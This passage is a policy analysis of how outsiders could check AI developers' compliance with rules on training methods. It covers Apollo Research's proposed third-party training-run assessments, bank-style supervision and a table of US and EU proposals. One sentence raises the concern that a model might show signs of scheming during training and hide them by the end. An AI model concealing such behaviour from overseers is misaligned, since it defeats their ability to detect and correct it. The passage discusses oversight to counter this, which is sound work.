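Checking whether developers follow any of the three rules requires records that developers keep secret. Outside testers usually get access to a nearly finished model for a short time. When Apollo Research briefly tested GPT-6 Astra, it could read the model's chain of thought on only two days. Such tests show how a model behaves, but can't reveal how much RL it received or what its graders rewarded.

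Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls for outsiders to examine the training itself. Its main concern is that a model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and hide them by the end. It proposes three kinds of access:

1. Assessors test versions of the model saved during training.
2. They inspect the examples used for fine-tuning, the RL environments and reward models, and records of the model's attempts.
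3. They review a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

Testing saved versions of a model is the easiest kind of access to arrange, but it would reveal little about compliance with any of the three rules. Inspectors would need the second kind of access to check episodes and rewards. The log would help them find out why a developer changed a grader or added a dataset. Because Apollo's plan covers only the training after pretraining, inspectors checking a cap on RL compute would also need accounts of the compute used at each stage and records of where the pretraining text came from.

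Developers have good reasons to resist giving assessors access to their training runs and data. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as a better algorithm. A developer can protect the first kind by letting assessors work only on its own machines and limiting how much they can copy. It has to rely on confidentiality agreements for the second kind, since assessors can't forget what they have learned. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or small slices of data. It doesn't expect assessors to delay releases, because they could work while training continued. It also doesn't expect a law requiring this access to arrive in time.

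There may not be enough inspectors either. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, found that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government staff might work faster and more independently than private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. Governments would still need enough staff and the right tools to keep up with every release.

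In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues for oversight closer to the kind governments apply to banks. A law would forbid training above a certain amount of compute unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at every level. They would also have discretion to ask for changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

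Supervision suits rules about training methods because developers can easily follow the wording of such rules while defeating their purpose. If a supervisor found that a developer had used no RL on a model but had trained it on a trillion tokens from an RL-trained teacher model, the supervisor could object without waiting for a new law. But this discretion also allows arbitrary decisions and leaves companies unsure how to comply. Wills also warns that supervisors may defer to an industry that pays far better than government, and that hackers may target the secrets supervisors hold.

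### What governments had proposed by December 2026

None of the main US proposals appears to contain a rule on training methods. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that are still before Congress. The table also includes the White House accord (voluntary commitments from September 2026) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Proposal | What it mainly asks for | Rule on training methods? |
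|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | None described |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | None described |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government testers inside companies, safety standards and liability for harm | None described, but a regulator could limit "inputs" to development |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | None described |
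| EU code of practice | Safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports | No limit on RL, episode length or type of reward |

The EU comes closest to requiring disclosure, since its AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document their training methods and what they designed the model to optimise for. Regulators could use that information to check compliance with a rule on training, but the Act doesn't tell developers which methods to use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says governments are converging on rules that make developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such rules let each company choose its own methods.

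The draft SAFE AI Act could go further. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let CAISI, the AI centre in the US Commerce Department, make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". RL compute is arguably such an input, so CAISI might be able to cap it. A ban on outcome-based reward would be harder to justify under that wording. Hashim and colleagues see the clause mainly as a way to slow development and to stop AI from doing AI research without people.

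Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, so July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The draft has one Republican backer. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so states could also try to regulate training methods.

Auditors might influence training sooner than a statute would. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act under which licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate and recommend changes. Such an auditor could recommend a shorter horizon for one risky training run without anyone having to define the right horizon for every run. But the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and an auditor would need better evidence than anyone has yet published to insist on a shorter horizon.
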